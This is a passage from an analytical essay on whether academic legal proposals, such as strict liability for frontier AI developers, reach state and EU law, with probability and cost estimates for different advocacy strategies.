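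The technology industry had been pushing for simpler rules, and governments had never shown much interest in the liability proposal. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes diplomats as indifferent, and notes that the EU was already extending its product liability law to software. That law, which doesn't require proof of negligence, is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Civil society groups asked for new rules in an *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025). Nannini, in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, argued that the withdrawal would leave companies with 27 different national systems. The Commission confirmed the withdrawal that summer anyway.

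### What other scholars object to

Ramakrishnan, the leading academic defender of negligence in this debate, worries that strict liability would make developers pay for a model's harms without rewarding them for its benefits to everyone else. His example is a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and robs a cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer had to pay for the theft, it might withhold a useful teaching tool. Weil replies that governments can reward such benefits with grants and tax credits. H5224 avoids the problem by excluding deliberate misuse, but the ARCH Act doesn't.

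Ramakrishnan also argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating dangers, because their findings can become evidence against them. He accepts that negligence has this problem too, and he also wants regulation before release. Strict liability might reduce the problem, since even a careful company would owe compensation. But Weil's proposed punitive damages could make it worse, because a jury would base its estimate of the catastrophic risk partly on what the company knew.

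Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability makes people pay for insurance twice. If an AI product injures a patient, the patient's health insurer already covers the hospital bill. The developer's liability insurance would cover it again, and customers would pay for that through higher prices. This objection is serious for ordinary accidents, but weaker against H5224, which protects people who don't use the product, and against the ARCH Act, because few people carry enough insurance for a catastrophe. Geistfeld's view may matter more than most because he leads the project on AI liability at the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement of Torts.

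Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas fears that liability rules differing from state to state would burden small developers, and that judges lack the expertise to apply them. Weil answers that a company under strict liability has no compliance rules to follow, so in every state it has the same task of making its system safe enough to justify the risk of paying damages.

The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Ramakrishnan would also judge an AI agent by whether its conduct would be a crime or an intentional wrong in a human, and would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction. Victims of the phishing agent could therefore reach a jury under his rule as well as Weil's. The outcomes would differ only if the developer proved that it had been careful, in which case it would win under Ramakrishnan's rule and lose under H5224.

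Legislators can therefore find a respected professor who supports either position, but the disagreement probably isn't what stopped the bills. By Ramakrishnan's own account, scholars who want a stricter standard than negligence clearly outnumber those who defend it, yet no state has adopted strict liability for frontier AI.

### Where the chain broke

The first two of the five links from article to rule held. Legislators noticed Weil's argument, and at least three of them, Carson, Gu and Bores, found it persuasive or useful enough to sponsor legislation based on it. Weil made this easier by summarising his 80-page draft in short posts, and a Vox journalist wrote about it.

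The third link broke because the bills were introduced but never advanced. There is no recorded vote to show whether members feared lobbyists, doubted the idea or were just busy. Disclosure laws were easier to pass because the largest developers already published much of what those laws require, whereas strict liability would expose them to unpredictable costs. Teenagers' deaths forced legislatures to take up companion chatbots, but no accident like Weil's phishing example has done the same for AI liability.

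The fourth link, surviving the bargaining, was therefore never properly tested, although H5224 omitted Weil's punitive damages and compulsory insurance from the start. The fifth didn't arise. California did pass a much narrower liability rule in 2025, AB 316, which prevents defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Victims must still prove everything else under existing law.

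## Judging a plan to guide AI regulation by academic argument

Weil's bills stalled because no committee had to act on them. A scholar, funder or institute can look for a weakness like that before starting work.

### From a hope to an estimate

A plan needs a named decision-maker and a named decision, and a goal such as "better AI governance" has neither. A law professor who favours independent audits of frontier AI developers could, for example, aim to have New York's legislature amend the RAISE Act in its 2027 session to add an annual audit requirement like the one in Illinois.

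The professor can then estimate the probability that each of the five links from argument to rule holds, assuming the earlier ones have held. In New York the first two look strong, because an early draft of the RAISE Act required audits and some legislators already know the idea. The third is weak, since legislators would have to reopen a law that only takes effect on 1 January 2027. At the fourth, the big developers have less reason to resist than they did in 2025, because Illinois will require them to hire an auditor from 2028 anyway. The fifth depends partly on the federal government, since President Trump set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). It helps to write a reason beside each estimate, because doubling all five probabilities makes the total 32 times too high.

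A judgment of such a plan should start with the base rate, where one exists. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI bills in state legislatures that year and 144 new laws, a rate of 12 per cent. Of the 136 laws that MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* had counted by late November, 110 put no duties on private developers or on businesses using AI.

Next comes the subtraction:

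difference made = chance of the rule with the work − chance of the rule without it

Secure AI, the non-profit that helped to amend the Illinois bill, may well press New York to require audits regardless of what any professor writes. A professor who argued for audits could then be on the winning side but have made almost no difference. Considering this in advance may lead the professor to choose a different topic. For example, it is unclear how Illinois's auditors should judge a vague promise in a company's safety framework. An article on that would have fewer competitors, and its readers would be working to a deadline.

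The last step is to compare the result with other uses of the same months, such as filing a court brief, working for a legislative committee or helping someone else's campaign.

### Seven plans

The table lists six common plans and a seventh, which is to keep a proposal ready for a crisis.

| Plan | How it usually fails | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in a leading journal and wait | Nobody with a say in the law reads the article | Two years after the draft went online, only other scholars have cited it |
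| Write for a pending case | The parties settle, or the court decides on another ground | Neither side's lawyers use the argument |
| Comment on a proposed rule | Staff made the main choices before they asked for comments | The final rule answers the comment in a sentence and changes no text |
| Serve on an expert commission | Legislators keep the findings and drop the costly duties | A draft bill quotes the principles but not the recommendations |
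| Draft a model bill with a sponsor and advocates | The committee never votes | The sponsor reintroduces the bill with no new co-sponsors |
| Train judges and officials | The people trained never decide a relevant question | After three years, few of them hold posts that deal with AI |
| Prepare a proposal before a crisis | The crisis raises a different problem, or staff pick up someone else's text | No legislative aide knows that the proposal exists |

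Publishing an article and waiting requires the least beyond the article itself, but it has the worst odds. According to figures from Tom Smith's Web of Law project, quoted on TaxProf Blog, 5.2 per cent of law review articles get half of all citations and 40 per cent get none. The plan makes most sense for a question that courts will face repeatedly for years, as they have with fair use, and little sense for a new duty that only a legislature can create, because legislators don't have to look for arguments.

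Judges in a pending case must decide something, so scholars already have an occasion to make their argument. But the argument has to be about what existing law requires, and it may compete with many others, as in the OpenAI copyright dispute, which drew dozens of outside briefs. A settlement can also remove the occasion, as Anthropic's did before any appeals court could review Judge Alsup's reasoning on fair use.

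Commenting on a proposed rule is the easiest way to reach a decision-maker who has to respond. Academics' comments have had almost no measured influence at the SEC, but a comment may take days where an article takes months. SIEPR advises researchers to answer the questions an agency asks in its proposal, since those often mark points on which staff are undecided, and to correct errors in how the agency describes existing studies. Several experts can write together to show that they agree, and a comment can cite a working paper. SIEPR also wants universities to reward commenting regardless of its results, because the effect of one comment is hard to measure. That would get more professors to comment, but it would reward useless comments as much as useful ones.

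Commissions have the best documented effect on the wording of laws, since California's legislators copied parts of the 2025 expert report into SB 53. Few scholars are invited to join one, but others can comment on a commission's draft, which takes about as long as commenting on a proposed rule.

A drafted bill saves legislators work. When reporters interviewed 44 state legislators who had backed model bills, several asked why they should write a bill from scratch when they could copy one, according to the Center for Public Integrity. A quarter could not recall where the idea for their bill had come from, so a professor who succeeds this way may never get the credit. Weil got no further than finding sponsors in two states. Franks got much further with intimate images, but she had a campaign organisation and years to work on the issue.

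Training has experimental-style evidence behind it. The economics course for federal judges probably changed some criminal sentences. But training is slow. A commenter on *AI safety policy needs to train legal practitioners*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that training lawyers is a plan for medium to long timelines and is unreliable if AI becomes dangerous within a few years. Funding is also a concern, because companies with cases in the federal courts helped fund the judges' course. A course on AI law funded by AI developers would deserve the same suspicion.

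Painter's rule for lawyers and Warren's consumer agency are good precedents for the seventh plan. Each author had put the idea in writing before the crisis and was still there to push for it when the crisis came. An article is much less likely to be found in the few weeks when it could influence the law if its author has moved on to another subject.

For a scholar with no invitation and no sponsor, the best of these is usually whichever one can be used now, in an open case, an open comment period or a bill already moving. If there is no such opening, drafting a bill or preparing for a crisis is better than waiting for citations.

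### How long a proposal about AI stays usable

Waiting for a crisis works only if the proposal still makes sense when the crisis arrives. Painter's rule took six years to go from article to statute, but it still made sense because the duties of a company's lawyer had hardly changed. AI changes much faster. In 2025 researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked specialists and forecasters about AI's effect on the risk of epidemics. They found that language models had already crossed capability thresholds that the experts had not expected until after 2030, according to the centre's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

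A proposal with a 30 per cent chance of going out of date each year has a 34 per cent chance of surviving three years (0.7³) and a 12 per cent chance of surviving six. If the yearly chance is 5 per cent, the figures are 86 and 74 per cent. Both rates are guesses, but they are plausible for two different kinds of proposal. A rate near 30 per cent suits a definition based on how much computing power a developer used in training, since developers can now also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers. A rate near 5 per cent suits the principle that someone must pay when an AI system does something that would be a wrong if a human did it. Rhode Island's liability bill contained both in 2025, but by 2026 its drafters had dropped the computing threshold and kept the principle.

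Politics can make a proposal outdated as quickly as technology does. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, and legislators in other states introduced about a dozen similar bills the next year. MultiState found that none of them became law, and Colorado postponed its own law to June 2026. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), published by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, describes the broad frameworks as losing ground in the 2026 sessions to narrow rules on products such as chatbots. Regardless of its merits, a model bill drafted in 2024 to extend Colorado's approach to other states was therefore out of favor within two years.

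One response is to write proposals on the assumption that their details will prove wrong. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, calls its version "radical optionality". LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as research and policy that keep technical and regulatory choices open, for instance by giving officials the information, skills and legal authority to decide later. The idea is sensible, but legislators can easily bargain away flexible powers, as California's did with the attorney general's power to update the definitions in SB 53. A scholar can more simply put every figure likely to become outdated in a separate, dated schedule, so that anyone using the draft three years later knows what to check.

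### An article alone, or an article with a bill

The following comparison is between two ways a professor could promote the same argument for a new duty on AI developers. In the first, the professor only publishes an article. In the second, the professor also spends half a year drafting a bill, visiting legislators' offices and supporting whoever sponsors it. Either approach succeeds if some state adopts a law containing the duty within five years, the law lasts, and no similar law would have passed anyway.

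| Input | Article alone | Article, bill and sponsor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A legislator notices the argument | 10% | 90% | Assumption |
| 2. That legislator sponsors a bill | 10% | 40% | Assumption |
| 3. The legislature passes it | 12% | 12% | Reported rate for AI bills in 2025 |
| 4. The duty survives bargaining | 35% | 35% | Inferred from reported counts |
| 5. The law stays in force | 80% | 80% | Assumption |
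| No similar law would have passed anyway | 50% | 50% | Assumption |
| Chance of making the difference | 0.017% | 0.60% | Product of the rows above |
| Cost | $90,000 | $200,000 | Estimated from reported figures |
| Cost per law changed | $540 million | $33 million | Cost divided by chance |

The figure for the fourth link comes from two counts. The National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). MultiState found 26 new laws with specific duties for private developers or users of AI, which is 4.4 per cent of 589. Multiplying a 12 per cent chance of passing by a 35 per cent chance of keeping the duty gives a similar figure, 4.2 per cent. The match is rough because the two organisations probably defined the subject differently.

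For the cost of the article, the source is an old estimate by Richard Neumann, a law professor at Hofstra University. ABA Journal's *What Is the Cost of a Law Review Article* reported his range in 2011, from $25,000 for an assistant professor at a lower-paying school to $100,000 for a well-paid professor at a top one, mostly in salary. Prices have since risen by something like 45 per cent, and $90,000 is about the middle of the adjusted range. For the half-year of drafting, LawAI's spending is a guide. It spent $5.1 million in 2025 with an average of about 24 staff, or $212,000 each, so six months of one person's work costs a little over $100,000. (The salary itself is only about half of that. LawAI's *(Senior) Research Scholar (General Track)* offers between $100,000 and $121,000 a year for the junior post.)

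The drafted bill costs about twice as much as an article but is 36 times as likely to make the difference. An extra $110,000 raises the chance of success by 0.59 percentage points if spent on the bill and by 0.02 points if spent on another 1.2 articles.

The least reliable inputs are the first two in the left-hand column, which together mean that 1 per cent of articles find a sponsor on their own. Nobody has measured this. If the true figure were 10 per cent, the article alone would cost $54 million per law changed, which is still more than the bill. The two plans cost the same only if about 16 per cent of articles find a sponsor on their own, which is hard to believe when 40 per cent are never cited.

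The third link matters more for whether either plan is worth doing. The journalists who traced model bills found that slightly more than 20 per cent became law, and at that rate the drafted bill would cost $20 million per law changed. But organised groups with lobbyists promoted those bills, often in several states. If large developers fight the proposed duty, as they probably would with Weil's, the rate may be closer to 2 per cent, which would raise the cost to about $200 million.

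The calculation leaves out that other scholars, students and courts may use the article for decades, and that universities pay for it whether or not a law results. It also gives no value to a failed bill, although such a bill can prepare the way for a weaker one, as SB 1047 did for SB 53.

### What the institutes say they are doing

LawAI has the most explicit theory of change among the groups that produce legal research on AI. It also advises governments and others, and runs fellowships and events to build the field. *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* says LawAI's staff turn "vague wish lists into concrete text" and prepare research before a topic becomes fashionable, because chances to change policy arise without warning. This approach agrees well with the evidence, which favours drafted text, direct contact and early preparation over publication alone.

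LawAI's claims about its results are harder to accept as they stand. It says its analysis has been "central to key debates" in American AI policy and has "significantly shaped" how the EU implements its AI Act. The annual report describes three episodes that can be used to check these claims.

In April 2025, LawAI sent comments recommending substantive changes to the draft California report, and it was satisfied with the final version in June. The dates are consistent with LawAI having influenced the report, but its satisfaction is not evidence that it did. Comparing the March draft and the June text with LawAI's comments and the other responses would show whether any change came from LawAI alone. LawAI has published its comments, so someone could do this in a day or two.

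In the same summer LawAI briefed congressional staff on the proposed federal ban on state AI laws. It argued that the ban raised problems under the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions with little to do with the budget out of budget bills. Senators then removed the ban by an ordinary vote of 99 to 1. The legal argument may have helped the ban's opponents, but it didn't decide the vote, and the majority was too large to have depended on one organisation's memos.

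The European claim is the strongest. Christoph Winter, LawAI's director, advised the EU's AI Office on the safety chapter of the code of practice, so he could influence the text directly. But the claim lacks an example of a passage that would have been different without him. LawAI can also point to an effect on staffing, as two of its former researchers joined the AI Office in 2025 and two more had accepted offers for 2026. The office might otherwise have hired equally good lawyers, though.

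GovAI says it produces analysis for decision-makers and trains people to fill their staff shortages. It spent $11.9 million in 2025. About 60 per cent of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship, but this doesn't prove that the training works. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and hosted 81 fellows. People who were selected from so many applicants, and wanted this career enough to apply, might have found such jobs without the fellowship. GovAI has just built its first full database of where its alumni went. If it also tracked the applicants who narrowly missed a place, it could measure how much the fellowship adds.

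Some groups encourage legal research on AI without explaining how its findings would get from law professors to legislators. Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024), for example, announced a new Center for Law & AI Risk in *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* and argued that lawyers have a distinctive role to play. They see getting an AI system to do what its developer intends as a version of the familiar problem of making an agent serve a principal, and lawyers are trained to write rules for such situations. They list dozens of good research questions, from antitrust to tax, and offer scholars workshops and a community.

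Funders give reasons similar to the institutes' own. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommends LawAI because legislators need legal expertise to draft rules that survive a court challenge, and because people LawAI trained now hold influential positions. Coefficient Giving, which also funds GovAI, limits its AI governance programme to work likely to matter for global catastrophic risks. It is also hiring grantmakers, operators and "policy entrepreneurs" for American AI policy. Kingdon used the last term for people who promote a proposal for years until a policy window opens, so this funder, at least, seems to think that research needs people to promote it.

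*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from July 2026, takes this much further. Its author, who runs the think tank CeSIA and admits to a conflict of interest, argues that additional effort does more good in advocacy than in research. The essay estimates that American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. It also cites a count of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

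The ratio alone is weak evidence, since nobody knows what the right ratio is. The meetings are better evidence, though 2023 was unusual because the EU was finishing its AI Act. The essay's main claim is that policymakers don't act because most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. That doesn't explain why California's legislators dropped audits from SB 53. They knew the experts' case for outside assessment and gave way only when companies objected, and more conversations would not have removed their objections. The essay is more convincing on the need for repetition. It cites research in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation, among the best persuasion methods tested, moved attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. A single briefing for a busy aide is unlikely to do more.

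### The case against trying

Even a plan with good odds may do harm, because governments can use scholars as political cover. Newsom vetoed one AI bill, appointed experts, and then signed a much weaker bill, SB 53, that quoted them. Readers of its findings could easily suppose that the experts had endorsed its contents, but the experts took no position on any bill and favoured outside assessment, which the law doesn't require. A scholar who joins a commission can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that members may say publicly where the law departs from their advice.

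Gaining influence also reduces independence, often without anyone asking for a favour. The CeSIA essay describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The drafters named no specific risk because they feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign. The drafters may have been right about their audience, but officials who read the submission did not learn from it which risks worried them.

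A less obvious version of this problem arises when the same people advise on rules and then comment on them. LawAI's director advised the AI Office on the code of practice, and LawAI is now publishing a legal commentary on the part of the AI Act that the code is meant to implement. Courts and companies will use commentaries like this to judge whether the code correctly implements the Act. Such overlap is not improper, since academics who help to draft a law often write about it afterwards and know it best. But readers should give the commentary less weight when it defends the code than when it criticises it. A field that depends on a few funders has a similar problem, because researchers learn which questions get money.

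The most serious objection is that the proposal may be wrong. A mistake in an article does little damage, but the same mistake in a statute binds people until a legislature repeals it. Rhode Island's second liability bill would probably have taken away claims that injured patients have today. It died in committee, as both good and bad proposals often do.

Defenders reply that rare successes can make up for many failures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* gives an example from outside law. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The letter lists MATS among the grantees that turned out to be important but didn't seem so at first.

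The arithmetic can support this reply. Suppose the new law would prevent one incident costing $1 billion, the property damage threshold for a catastrophic risk under the state laws. Using the probabilities in the table, the drafted bill is worth about $6 million and costs $200,000, and even the article alone is worth $168,000 and costs $90,000. But if there is also a 40 per cent chance that the proposal is mistaken and would do as much harm as a good one would prevent, only a fifth of the value is left (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). The bill is then worth $1.2 million, still more than it costs, but the article is worth only $34,000.

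The reply also suits a funder better than a scholar. A funder with a hundred grants can expect a few to succeed, but a professor may have time for only five serious campaigns in a career and will most likely see all of them fail. Nobody can test the reply with only a list of successes. A funder that believes it could publish the outcome of every legal proposal it paid for, including those that no legislator took up.
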